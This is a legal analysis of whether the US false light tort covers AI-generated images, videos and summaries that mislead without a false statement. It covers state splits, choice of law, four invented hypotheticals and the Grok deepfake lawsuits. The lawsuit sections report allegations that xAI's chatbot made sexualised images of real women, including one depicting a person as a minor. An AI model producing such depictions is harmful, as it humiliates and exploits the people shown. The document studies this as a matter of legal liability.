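# Can the US false light tort reach AI-generated depictions that mislead without stating a false fact?

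## What false light is, and four AI depictions to test it on

False light is a tort, a civil wrong for which one person can sue another, under the privacy law of many US states. It covers publicity that leaves the public with a false and highly offensive impression of someone. Suppose police question a schoolteacher on a Tuesday because she was a witness. Her neighbour uses an AI tool to make a realistic picture of her in handcuffs and posts it publicly, without labelling it as AI-generated, over the caption "Questioned by police on Tuesday". The caption is true, but most people who see the post will wrongly believe that police arrested her.

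False light depends on the position in which publicity puts a person, so it is an obvious candidate for AI depictions that mislead without stating anything untrue. A lawyer would probably think first of defamation, but that tort requires a false statement of fact that harms a person's reputation, and nobody here wrote a false sentence. Whether false light reaches these depictions depends on several separate requirements, which judges developed for newspapers, magazines and films. Some states reject false light altogether.

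### The rule and its elements

Tort law in the United States is mostly state common law, which judges develop case by case. For false light, most courts start from section 652E of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977). The Restatement summarizes the common law and is written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Chicago-Kent Law Review's *2012 Summer Candidacy Program Materials* (2012) reprint the section with its official comments. Section 652E makes anyone liable who "gives publicity to a matter concerning another" and thereby puts that person before the public in a false light, if the false light would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person" and whoever gave the publicity knew that the matter and the resulting light were false, or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

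In false light law, publicity means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. An article in a newspaper of small circulation is enough, but telling one person or a small group is not.

The matter must also concern the plaintiff, the person who sues. Digital Media Law Project's *False Light* lists this element as a requirement that the publication identify the plaintiff. It doesn't have to name them. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a newspaper runs an article about Washington taxi drivers who cheat their passengers, with a photograph of a driver who never cheated anyone. His face ties him to the accusation, and a realistic AI likeness can tie its subject to a scene in the same way.

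A false light can concern a person's character, conduct or beliefs. The Restatement's examples include a magazine that publishes an inferior poem under a renowned poet's name, and a Republican's nominating petition that keeps a Democrat's name after he asks for its removal. In the example closest to the handcuffs image, a careless driver knocks down a ten-year-old girl through no fault of her own. Two years later, a magazine prints a genuine photograph of her lying in the street, beside an article on negligent children, with the caption "They Ask to Be Killed". The caption does not name her, but pairing it with the photograph creates the falsehood.

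However, the first comment to section 652E creates a difficulty for any depiction without a false sentence, because it requires that the matter published about the plaintiff "is not true". This is a problem for the teacher if "matter" means each separate statement, since the only statement about her is accurate, but not if it means the whole post, including the picture. The cases of the taxi driver and the injured girl fit the wider reading better, but a defendant could still quote the comment. California's pattern jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1802. False Light* (2025), mostly avoids the problem by its wording. Jurors must decide whether the defendant disclosed "information or material" that showed the plaintiff in a false light, and the question about the defendant's state of mind refers to a "false impression".

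The requirement that a depiction be highly offensive excludes trivial errors, such as a wrong address or date in a biography, even deliberate ones. The drafters wanted a "major misrepresentation" of someone's character, history, activities or beliefs that would seriously offend a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position. Flattering inventions can be harder to judge. In another illustration, a broadcaster dramatises a pilot's emergency landing and adds scenes, which it knows to be false, of him praying and reassuring passengers. The scenes don't reflect badly on him, and the Restatement leaves it to a jury to decide whether they would be highly objectionable to a reasonable man in his position.

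The last element is the defendant's state of mind. Lawyers call the required state "actual malice", which means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and doesn't require ill will. The drafters wrote it into section 652E because of a 1967 Supreme Court decision, *Time, Inc. v. Hill*, and left open whether negligence might sometimes be enough. The clause covers both the falsity of the matter and the false light in which it would put the plaintiff. Someone who knows that the caption is true and gives no thought to what the picture adds is a harder case than someone who picked the picture for what it adds.

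### Where the tort came from

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in "The Right to Privacy", published in the *Harvard Law Review*, that instantaneous photography and an aggressive press had exposed private life in ways that existing law did not address. They pointed to a long-standing feeling that the law should provide a remedy for the unauthorised circulation of private people's portraits. They were concerned with exposure and hardly discussed falsehood. Courts took up the idea slowly, at first mainly in cases against advertisers who used people's photographs without permission. By 1940 judges in only twelve states had recognised a right of privacy.

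William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the mid-century, organised this scattered case law into the scheme that courts still use. *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010) traces its development. His 1941 treatise sorted the cases into groups recognisable as three of the later torts, but not false light. He first included false light in lectures at the University of Michigan in 1953, based on what he called a "rather amorphous appearance in half a dozen cases". His 1960 article "Privacy" set out all four torts: intrusion on a person's seclusion, public disclosure of embarrassing private facts, false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. As chief reporter, or lead drafter, of the Second Restatement, he included the same four in its text.

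Prosser worried about the tort he had created. In 1960 he asked whether false light was "swallowing up and engulfing the whole law of public defamation", and so letting plaintiffs get around protections for speakers that defamation law had developed over centuries. Much of the later hostility to the tort repeats that worry. Richards and Solove object instead that Prosser's four narrow categories gave privacy law legitimacy but also stopped it from growing. They argue that courts now struggle to adapt the torts to newer technology, and applying a 1977 text to a chatbot may raise the same difficulty.

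State courts nevertheless took the Restatement as their starting point. The Tennessee Supreme Court (2001) adopted section 652E with modifications, and the Ohio Supreme Court (2007) worked from Prosser's list and the section's wording. The American Law Institute is preparing a replacement, the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which will cover both defamation and privacy. The Institute's members approved a first draft in 2026, which includes a section on defamation by implication, where the stated facts are true but what they imply is false. The 1977 text is still the Institute's position on false light because the draft covers only defamation.

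### How it differs from defamation

The two torts often arise from the same facts. Under the Restatement, a plaintiff can plead both but recover only once for a single instance of publicity. The torts differ on three points that matter for AI depictions.

Warren and Brandeis wrote that defamation deals only with injury to a person's standing in the community, and that the effect on the person's own feelings is no essential part of the claim. False light protects a person's interest in not appearing before the public "otherwise than as he is". *Illuminating False Light* (Duncan, 2020) describes whether this is a separate interest as contested and sets out both sides from Canada, where an Ontario court recognised the tort in 2019. The judge saw a distinct privacy right to control how one presents oneself to the world. The Canadian scholar Chris Hunt argues that the interest is really reputation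 and that the tort overlaps too much with defamation to be worth having. The answer affects AI cases, because a court that thinks the tort protects only reputation has little reason to extend it to a depiction that embarrasses someone without lowering anybody's opinion of them.

The two torts also differ in the audience they require. Defamation requires publication, meaning communication to at least one person other than the one described, so a single email can be enough. False light requires publicity, which means a wider audience, so the same email would normally fail however false and cruel its contents. This difference gave courts little trouble with newspapers, since anything they printed met both requirements. It matters more for a tool that answers people one at a time, because an answer may count as publication but not publicity.

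False light, unlike defamation, does not require harm to reputation. The poet can sue over the spurious poem whether or not it is bad enough to be libellous. So can a war hero whose film biography gives him an invented romance, although nobody would think less of him for it. In practice the two torts overlap heavily. The Judicial Council of California quotes the state's courts as saying that a highly offensive false light will usually be defamatory too, and that a false light claim added to a defamation claim is "essentially superfluous". False light adds to defamation mainly where a false depiction hurts or humiliates someone without damaging their reputation, and AI image tools can produce such depictions at very little cost.

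### How a generative model depicts a real person

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a user's request, called a prompt. The company that trains it adjusts a vast number of internal values until the model is good at predicting or reconstructing existing material. A text model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a range of more and less probable candidates. Mike Masnick wrote in an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page that the process is probabilistic, so the same request gives a slightly different result each time. Many image models start with random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture that fits the prompt. A model can depict a real person, such as a senator, if its training material contained many pictures or articles about them. For a private person, one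 uploaded photograph is enough. Search tools instead fetch web pages that mention the person, and the model condenses them. None of these processes checks whether the scene took place or whether the summary leaves a fair impression. The user may type only eight words, and the model may add the handcuffs, the expression and the police car. The company offering the tool normally delivers the output within seconds, with no checks beyond automated filters, and some chatbots post their replies directly in public threads. A depiction can therefore reach an audience although no human composed it, checked it or meant to publish it.

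The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to the public, the user writes the prompt, and the host makes the result available online, though one company may fill several of these roles. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a defamation claim does not require a human author, because the tort rests on culpability and publication. False light has stricter requirements for both fault and communication, so the argument does not automatically apply to it.

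### Four invented depictions

The four depictions that follow are invented, and so are the people in them. Each puts pressure on a different part of the rule.

In the handcuffs case described earlier, a person used AI to make an unlabelled, realistic picture of a teacher who was only a witness, chose a true caption and posted both for anyone to see. Those facts leave little doubt about publicity or who acted, so the case isolates the question of whether a picture and a true sentence can together amount to a falsehood. It is also the most familiar of the four. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) cites press coverage of AI-made pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, and the same technique works on a teacher.

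The clinic summary is text only. A search tool answers questions about a doctor who reported a fraud his clinic committed. Everything in the answer is true, but the order of the sentences suggests that he took part. The model's wording varies, so of the 3,000 people who ask separately, only 150 read an answer that makes him look guilty. This case tests whether the arrangement of true sentences can create a false light, whether 150 private answers add up to publicity, and what knowledge means when no person wrote or read the text before it went out.

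In the swimsuit example, a user gives a chatbot a photograph of a private woman and asks for a version of her in a revealing swimsuit. The chatbot produces the image and labels it as AI-made. In one version of the example, the chatbot posts the image in a public thread, and in the other, the image stays in a private chat with the user. The woman is equally unwilling in both, so any difference in outcome comes from the audience. The label raises a separate difficulty because a viewer who reads it knows that she never posed. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports a similar suit by a content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She claims that the company used AI to make a fake version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude.

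The embrace video is the mildest of the four. A satirist shares a labelled AI video of a senator warmly embracing a rival she has opposed for years. The video shows nothing shameful, and appearing friendly with a rival would improve some politicians' standing. But it attributes to her a warmth that she may find insulting, much as the petition attributed a Republican allegiance to a Democrat. The case tests how the tort treats satire and labels, what a public official must prove, and whether a friendly gesture can ever be highly offensive.

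### The order of the questions

For an AI depiction, taking Section 652E's conditions in a slightly different order from the one listed saves work, because if an early condition fails, the later ones don't matter.

1. Which state's law governs the claim, and does that state recognise false light?
2. If no statement in the depiction is false, does the depiction as a whole still leave a false impression of the plaintiff?
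3. Would reasonable viewers take it as showing something real, given any label, satirical purpose or fictional setting?
4. Did it receive publicity, or did it reach only one person, or many people one at a time?
5. Which of the developer, the deployer, the user and the host is responsible for it, and what did that party know or recklessly disregard?
6. Would the false light be highly offensive to a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position?
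7. Where false light fails, or gives too little, which other claims and remedies remain?

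## Whether the governing state recognises false light

One state's law will govern the claim, so a defence lawyer will usually work out which state that is before studying the depiction. If the schoolteacher lives in Minneapolis and sues her neighbour for false light over the handcuffs image, the judge will dismiss that claim without deciding what the picture conveys, because Minnesota doesn't recognise the tort. If she lives in Cleveland, she can go on to prove the rest of her case, because Ohio recognises it.

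### The division among the states

Most states allow false light claims, according to *A ray of hope to eliminate false light*, a post critical of the tort published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The leading decisions in thirteen states are split as follows.

| State | Leading decision | Can a plaintiff sue for false light? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Cain v. Hearst Corp. (1994) | No |
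| Minnesota | Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores (1998) | No, though the same opinion adopted the other three privacy torts |
| Colorado | Denver Publishing Co. v. Bueno (2002) | No |
| Florida | Jews for Jesus v. Rapp (2008) | No, but defamation by implication is available |
| North Carolina | Renwick v. News & Observer (1984) | No |
| New York | Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr (2000) | No; privacy claims depend on statute |
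| Virginia | WJLA-TV v. Levin (2002) | No; privacy claims depend on statute |
| Massachusetts | ELM Medical Laboratory v. RKO General (1989) | No |
| California | Eisenberg v. Alameda Newspapers (1999) | Yes, unless the claim repeats a defamation claim |
| Arizona | Godbehere v. Phoenix Newspapers (1989) | Yes, except over a public official's official acts |
| Tennessee | West v. Media General (2001) | Yes, within defamation's time limits |
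| Ohio | Welling v. Weinfeld (2007) | Yes |
| Missouri | Meyerkord v. Zipatoni (2008) | Partly; the state's highest court has not fully accepted the tort |

Osorio, whose article in the *NYU Annual Survey of American Law* collects the states that reject false light, marks the Massachusetts case as abrogated by a 1990 decision, United Truck Leasing v. Geltman. That decision changed the test for interference with contracts, a claim the laboratory had also pleaded, but did not change the court's refusal to recognise false light.

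Missouri's recognition of false light is less settled than lists of recognising states suggest. Zipatoni, a marketing company, set up a website for a covert advertising campaign. The registration still listed Greg Meyerkord, who had left the company years earlier, and bloggers blamed him. An intermediate appeals court let him sue for false light if he could plead actual malice. Brooks Pierce's *Missouri Court of Appeals Recognizes False Light Invasion of Privacy* noted at the time that the state's highest court had yet to rule definitively. In 2013, in Farrow v. Saint Francis Medical Center, the Missouri Supreme Court declined to revisit a 1986 decision refusing false light to plaintiffs whose real complaint was ordinary libel. Meyerkord's kind of claim probably survives because nobody had told a plain lie about him.

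New York reached its position differently. Its highest court refused in 1902 to recognise any common-law right of privacy, and the legislature responded with a statute against using someone's name or picture for advertising or trade without consent. That statute does little for a person whom a picture misrepresents, as the Messenger case shows. A fourteen-year-old model had posed for a teen magazine, which used the photographs to illustrate a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three men. A jury awarded the model $100,000, but the New York Court of Appeals held that she had no claim under the statute, whatever readers might wrongly conclude about her, because the column was newsworthy and the pictures bore a real relationship to it. The teacher in the handcuffs image would have much the same difficulty in New York, because the misleading picture appears above a caption about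 a genuine news event.

### Why some courts refused the tort

Three objections to false light recur: it overlaps with defamation, it lets plaintiffs avoid defamation's safeguards, and its vagueness discourages speech. The Texas Supreme Court relied mainly on the first two in the case of Cain, a prisoner serving a life sentence for murder. He complained that the *Houston Chronicle* had tied him to a gang called the Dixie Mafia and to as many as eight killings, which was in substance an ordinary libel complaint. The federal appeals court that referred the case also asked which time limit would apply, since Texas gives libel plaintiffs only one year. The justices thought that false light would mostly duplicate defamation and, where it didn't, would let plaintiffs avoid limits that courts and legislators had created to protect speakers, such as privileges and reduced damages for publishers who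 correct mistakes. North Carolina's highest court had given similar reasons ten years earlier, when it rejected a university dean's claim over newspaper editorials.

The Florida litigation is closer to the problem that AI depictions raise. Bruce Rapp wrote in a Jews for Jesus newsletter that his Jewish stepmother, Edith, had begun to cry and had said yes when he asked whether she wanted to accept Jesus, Courthouse News reported. Brooks Pierce's *Florida Supreme Court Rejects False Light* summarises her argument that the statements were literally true but created a false impression of her beliefs. In *Jews for Jesus, Inc. v. Rapp* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida refused to recognise the tort, writing that it allows a plaintiff to "circumvent the strict requirements" that protect free expression in defamation law. The court also confirmed that Floridians can sue for defamation by implication,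 so someone whose reputation is harmed by true statements that create a false impression still has a remedy. The decision left no false light claim for someone whom a false portrayal offends without damaging their reputation, and the justices thought such cases too rare to justify the risk to speech.

A second Florida opinion, issued on the same day, involved a jury award of about $18 million for false light to a businessman named Joe Anderson. The *Pensacola News Journal* had accurately reported that he shot and killed his wife, and only afterwards mentioned that the authorities had found it to be a hunting accident. An appeals court threw out the award because he had sued too late for a defamation claim, and the Supreme Court let that result stand because Florida did not recognise false light. The clinic summary likewise puts true sentences in an order that suggests a crime.

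The Colorado justices objected mainly to the tort's vagueness. A Denver newspaper had profiled the Buenos as the city's biggest crime family, and Eddie Bueno, who had no criminal record, won a false light verdict because the profile grouped him with his siblings. The court reversed. It reasoned that a reporter can check whether a sentence is false and damaging but can't reliably predict what a jury will find highly offensive, and so will leave out material that the law allows. The Digital Media Law Project also lists this chilling effect and the overlap with defamation among the usual grounds for rejecting the tort.

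This objection is weak against the neighbour, who chose a picture of a woman in handcuffs she never wore. It is stronger for the company that offers the model, because a company that can't predict which outputs juries will find offensive may block all realistic depictions of real people, including satire.

### What the accepting courts answered

The Arizona Supreme Court recognised false light in a case brought by a county sheriff and his deputies over more than fifty newspaper pieces accusing them of misconduct. The court accepted that false light and defamation often cover the same facts, but held that false light compensates a separate injury, the plaintiff's own distress. It added that true information can cause this injury when its presentation creates a false implication. The false light claim still failed because the court refused to extend the tort to the official acts of public officers.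 An Arizona judge would therefore have to decide whether the senator's embrace of her rival depicts her in office or in private life. Since the joke depends on her political record, the satirist would have a fair argument that it depicts her in office.

Tennessee's highest court adopted false light in a case where the owner of a private probation business complained that a television station had implied that the owner had an affair with a judge. The court applied the short time limits for libel and slander and required plaintiffs to prove the harm they had suffered. A plaintiff in Cain's position therefore could not revive an expired libel claim there by calling it false light. That is a good answer to the Texas court's objection that false light lets plaintiffs evade the limits on libel claims, and it leaves that court with the narrower argument that the remaining cases aren't worth the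 trouble.

The Ohio Supreme Court thought those remaining cases were becoming more common. Lauri Weinfeld, in a feud with her neighbours the Wellings, printed handbills offering a reward for information about a rock thrown through a window. The handbills named nobody, but she distributed them at Mr Welling's workplace and his children's school, which implied that the family was involved. The court reasoned that the internet had made publicity cheap and easy, and that the law had to keep pace with people's greater ability to do harm. It wrote this in 2007, when making a convincing false photograph still took some skill, so its reasoning applies with more force to image generators.

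Torts scholars are still divided over false light, and its defenders include John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. The objection that it overlaps with defamation is a good guide to what courts will do, because most false light plaintiffs do allege something defamatory. The objection is weaker for AI depictions than for newspaper articles, because an AI depiction can show an invented scene that humiliates a private person without defaming them, and newspapers seldom invent such scenes.

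### Claims that merely repeat defamation

Some states that recognise false light deal with its overlap with defamation case by case. In California, if a plaintiff pleads both over the same publication, false meaning and injury, the judge will usually dismiss the false light count. The Eisenberg court stated the rule more strictly, saying that the false light claim succeeds or fails with the defamation claim. Plaintiffs don't necessarily get around the overlap by leaving defamation out of the complaint, as the Missouri plaintiffs with ordinary libel complaints found.

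Losing the false light count would matter little to the teacher. An image suggesting that police arrested her harms her reputation, so she would also plead defamation by implication and could still win on that count. But if the judge decided that the post could not reasonably carry the defamatory meaning, both counts would fail. The same applies to the doctor, since the clinic summary suggests a crime.

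The swimsuit image and the embrace video may not support a defamation claim for false light to duplicate, because showing a woman in a swimsuit or a politician being friendly isn't clearly defamatory. California and Texas therefore differ most over depictions that only humiliate or misrepresent, and less than the table suggests over those that accuse someone of wrongdoing.

### One governing law for a depiction seen everywhere

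Although an online picture reaches every state at once, the plaintiff cannot bring a separate claim in each state or freely choose which state's law applies. Most states follow a single publication rule, under which one edition or broadcast gives rise to one suit for all the harm it causes. The court then selects one state's law. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws (1971), whose section 153 covers invasions of privacy by mass communication and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. That is usually the plaintiff's home state at the time, if the material circulated there.

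If the teacher and her neighbour both live in Ohio, Ohio law governs, no matter how many people in Texas saw the post. The law of the senator's home state would normally govern her claim over the embrace video, even if the satirist works in New York.

Section 153 fits the clinic summary badly because it was written for a single edition or broadcast, and the search tool gave 3,000 people separate answers in varying words. A court might treat the answers as one communication because one system produced them, or it might apply the Restatement's general privacy rule, which depends on where the invasion occurred. Under either approach, the law of the doctor's home state would probably govern if patients there read the misleading version. If all 150 misled readers lived elsewhere, he would have trouble showing that his own state had the closest connection.

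Unlike courts that follow the Restatement, California courts compare how much ignoring each state's law would harm that state's policy. Suppose the doctor lives in Texas and sues a Californian search company in California. The company will argue that Texas has already decided how much protection Texans get. The doctor can reply that the Texas Supreme Court rejected the tort to protect speech, and that Texas has little reason to shield a Californian company from Californian law. The company probably has the better argument, because courts tend to locate this kind of injury where the plaintiff lives. But the question is open enough that a Texan with a good case might prefer to file in California.

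The place of filing matters in federal court as well, because a federal judge hearing a dispute between citizens of different states applies the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits. After an ordinary transfer for convenience, the new court still applies the original state's choice-of-law rules. In Atlantic Marine Construction v. US District Court (2013), the US Supreme Court made an exception for transfers that enforce a valid contract clause about where to sue. In those cases, the new court applies its own state's choice-of-law rules.

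Online services write such clauses into their terms. X, formerly Twitter, required users to sue it in California until November 2024, when new terms sent them to Texas, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024). The terms also choose the governing law, and ConductAtlas (2026) records a sentence extending both choices to X's US corporate affiliates. So X moved its users' disputes from a state that recognises false light to one that does not. Whether the move binds a particular plaintiff depends on what they agreed to. The woman in the swimsuit image may have no account, in which case the user who uploaded her photograph can't have signed away her rights.

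### St. Clair v. xAI

The best-known lawsuit over AI depictions of a real person has become a dispute about this question. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and New York resident, has a child with Elon Musk. On 15 January 2026 she sued his company xAI in a New York state court, and C.A. Goldberg, the firm representing her, says the case moved to federal court almost immediately. She alleges that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of her at the request of X users. She told Fortune that some of the images depicted her as a minor.

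MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, a manufacturing defect, a marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment among the plaintiff's claims. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* (2026) explains the central theory, that Grok is a defective product for which its maker is strictly liable. False light would have been an odd addition in New York. A statement on the plaintiff's behalf, reported by the Associated Press (2026), said that "any jurisdiction will recognize the gravamen" of her claims. Choosing claims on that basis is sensible for a plaintiff who is unsure which state's law will apply.

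xAI sued her in the Northern District of Texas at once, alleging that she had breached X's terms by suing in New York. She answers that the terms don't apply, because she is suing over images that others had made of her and not over her own use of the platform, according to Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair ... is taking on his AI empire*. Within days the New York judge had refused to grant interim relief and had asked why the case should not go to Texas, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reported. An order to transfer it followed.

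St. Clair then petitioned the federal appeals court in New York for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a lower court. In July the judge declined to delay the transfer while the petition was pending, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). She has called the company's Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying" and urged Judge Reed O'Connor to dismiss it, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* covers the most recent reported step, the company's August request that the Texas court let that suit proceed.

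None of this manoeuvring can give her a false light claim. New York's choice-of-law rules would most likely lead to New York law and the Texas terms to Texas law, and neither state recognises the tort. The case may still settle important questions about AI companies' liability, but it won't decide how false light applies to their products.

Other people suing over Grok have had more success in keeping their cases out of Texas. Four plaintiffs who say Grok made sexualised images of them brought a proposed class action in federal court in San José. xAI argued that three of them had clicked "Got it" on a notice of the updated terms and kept using their accounts, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which plaintiff saw which screen. The fourth plaintiff isn't alleged to use X at all.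 In late September the judge declined to pause or transfer the case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. In August, another Californian judge had ruled in a Grok user's separate privacy suit that the user never had reasonably conspicuous notice of the Texas venue clause, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint to bind*.

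Keeping a case in California makes a false light claim possible but does not guarantee it. The San José plaintiffs include people identified as coming from Ohio, New Jersey and South Carolina. Courts in Ohio and New Jersey accept the tort, but South Carolina's have not clearly adopted it. If the judge applied the law of each plaintiff's home state, plaintiffs depicted in nearly identical images could have different rights.

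### Where the Restatement stands

A new Restatement could eventually narrow the division, though not soon. The American Law Institute's Council approved work on *Torts: Defamation and Privacy* in January 2019, with law professors Lyrissa Lidsky and Robert Post as reporters. Members approved the first tentative draft on 20 May 2026, according to the Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). The draft has fourteen sections, including one on defamation by implication and four on publication. The Institute treats the approved draft as its position, and lawyers may cite it until the official text appears.

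As of early December 2026, the Institute had presented no later draft, and members had not voted on any section on the privacy torts. The draft's contents page lists the defamation material as "Division One", which suggests that privacy will follow separately.

In an interview for The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, Lidsky said that the 1977 text does not reflect the internet or AI. Defamation as Post described it in the same interview would not cover the senator's friendly embrace, so the reporters will have to decide whether anything else should. They could keep section 652E, narrow it, or reject it, as some courts have. Courts in Texas and Florida could ignore the result, which would matter most in states whose highest courts have never ruled on false light. Members could ordinarily vote on a privacy chapter no earlier than the next annual meeting, in Houston in May 2027.

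## Finding a false impression when no statement is false

Suppose the schoolteacher lives in Ohio, where she can sue for false light. Her neighbour's lawyer will point out that the post's only sentence is true. That doesn't protect the neighbour if the post as a whole leaves viewers believing something untrue about the teacher. But she still has to prove that what they believe is untrue, so lawyers who say that truth is no defence to false light are only partly right. If police really had arrested her, she would have no false light claim, however badly the picture humiliated her.

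Courts rarely dispute that a false impression can satisfy the falsity requirement. In *Solano v. Playgirl Inc* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied California law and required the plaintiff to show information that was "actually false or created a false impression about him". Under the District of Columbia rule, as described in the Digital Media Law Project's *District of Columbia*, the claim must rest on "the implication of a false fact". Schwartz's *Explaining and Justifying a Limited Tort of False Light Invasion of Privacy* (1991) argues for keeping only a narrow version of the tort, and it also treats falsity as a requirement separate from offensiveness.

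This requirement has defeated claims by people embarrassed by accurate pictures. In 1979 the television reporter Arnold Diaz took a film crew to a dump site in Newark to investigate leaking chemical drums. He confronted a man named Machleder, and the film accurately showed Machleder being angry and evasive. A jury found for Machleder on false light, but the appeals court reversed. According to LexPlug's *Machleder v. Diaz*, broadcasting an accurate picture of someone's behaviour creates no liability, even if the picture is unflattering.

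### Writing the impression down

An impression is hard to argue about until somebody writes it down. Four questions, taken in order, keep the argument honest:

1. What does the depiction lead viewers to believe about the plaintiff? The answer should be one sentence that a witness or a document could prove true or false.
2. Would a reasonable viewer come to believe that sentence from the whole depiction, seen the way people ordinarily see it?
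3. Is the sentence materially false?
4. Did the defendant convey it, or did viewers supply it themselves?

No court has adopted these as a formula, but judges do address each of them, often two or three at once. Many confused false light arguments come from skipping the first.

The answer to that first question must be something that can be proved false, such as "police arrested her" rather than "the post made her look bad." For the second, most courts borrow defamation's rule on meaning, section 563 of the Second Restatement, under which a communication means whatever its recipient "correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably" takes it to have been intended to express. Halliwell (1986), in *Defamation and Invasion of Privacy*, quotes the drafters' comment that the context includes everything people ordinarily hear or read along with the words. A caption should therefore be interpreted together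 with its picture.

Small errors don't count as material. The US Supreme Court's test, from the 1991 libel case Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, is whether the published version would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the truth. Schwartz found that courts also apply this rule, and defamation's rules on innuendo, to false light claims based on the same words. The fourth question is the hardest to apply to AI, because judges framed it around human authors, who may or may not have meant the implication.

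### Photographs beside the wrong words

The most useful precedents involve a genuine photograph that a publisher put next to words about something else. The Restatement's "They Ask to Be Killed" illustration is based on one of them, the Third Circuit's *Leverton v. Curtis Pub. Co* (1951). In 1947 a car nearly ran over a ten-year-old girl in Birmingham, Alabama, and a newspaper photographer took a picture of a bystander lifting her to her feet. The local paper printed the picture the next day, and she later conceded that this was lawful. Twenty months later, the *Saturday Evening Post* bought a print from a supplier of illustrations and ran it with an article on careless pedestrians. The caption was a general remark about children's "unpredictable darting through traffic". In a box beside the title, the magazine asked readers whether they invited massacre by their own carelessness.

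No sentence in the article was about her. The judges thought a later round-up of traffic accidents could have reused the picture freely, so the passage of time didn't make the magazine liable. They held it liable because the layout presented her as a frightful example of carelessness when, on the facts they had, the driver was the careless one. They upheld the jury's $5,000 award, although they thought the jury had been "pretty liberal with the defendant's money".

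The layout implied that the girl nearly died because she was careless, a false claim that is easy to put into words. The court remarked that it was not libellous, which makes the case a rare example of a harmful falsehood that defamation law would not have covered. However, the judges never used the phrase "false light". They asked whether the magazine had exceeded its privilege to publish a newsworthy picture, and Prosser and the Restatement later classified the case under the new tort.

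Two California decisions come close to a controlled experiment. Henri Cartier-Bresson photographed John Gill and his wife at their ice-cream stand in a Los Angeles market, his arm around her and his cheek against hers. In 1949 *Ladies' Home Journal* printed the picture with an essay called "Love". The caption warned that love at first sight "is a bad risk", and the essay said such love was wholly sexual and would end in divorce. In *Gill v. Curtis Publishing Co* (1952), the California Supreme Court reinstated the couple's complaint, reasoning that the caption and essay depicted them as people "whose only interest in each other is sex". The ruling gave them the right to a trial but did not decide whether the publisher was liable.

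A year later, in *Gill v. Hearst Publishing Co*, the California Supreme Court considered the photograph on its own. The couple had also sued Hearst, whose magazine *Harper's Bazaar* had first run the picture in 1947 with a short, warm article about everyday love. The majority held that publishing the photograph alone was lawful because the Gills had posed openly in a public market and nothing about the picture was discreditable. The couple could proceed only by alleging that Hearst had agreed to its use with the "Love" essay. The couple, the photograph and the lack of consent were the same in both cases, so the result depended on the accompanying words.

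If unauthorised use were the whole wrong in the photograph cases, the Gills' photograph should have been enough by itself. That is a problem for one objection to using these cases at all. Chance and Locke (2011), in *When Even the Truth Isn't Good Enough*, follow the law professor J. Clark Kelso in arguing that the cases are really about using someone's picture without permission and have little to do with false meaning. The first *Gill* decision has a different weakness, because "Their only interest in each other is sex" is hard to prove false, even about a happily married couple, and a judge today might well treat it as opinion.

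Duncan v. WJLA-TV, a 1984 decision of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., is closer to a modern video. A television crew filmed passers-by for a report on a treatment for genital herpes. The late broadcast showed Linda Duncan's face as the newsreader said that the treatment was not a cure for the twenty million Americans who have herpes. The sentence was accurate and didn't refer to her. The court held that a jury could find that the broadcast implied she had the disease. It rejected her claim over the early-evening version, which showed her but linked the words to her less closely.

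In Harrison v. Washington Post, by contrast, timing helped avoid a false impression. The District of Columbia's highest local court decided the case in 1978. A news programme showed film of police seizing men, two of whom they later released. According to the opinion on Justia, the commentator made sure those two were off screen when she reported that another man, Tyrone Gregory, had been charged with the robbery. The false light claim failed. The film showed a real seizure, and the commentator did not say that the wrong man had been charged.

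In a series of cases involving magazines with sexual content, the false impression came mostly from the setting. Jeannie Braun performed at a Texas amusement park with Ralph the Diving Pig, who swam to her for a bottle of milk. An editor at *Chic*, a hard-core men's magazine, got a picture of the act from the park's publicity director. According to the director, the editor had described *Chic* as a fashion magazine with readers like *Redbook*'s. *Chic* ran the picture with a joking caption about the pig, among cartoons and stories about sex. In the Fifth Circuit's *Braun v. Flynt* (1984), the jury had found "a false impression as to Mrs. Braun's reputation, integrity or virtue", although the caption contained nothing false about her.

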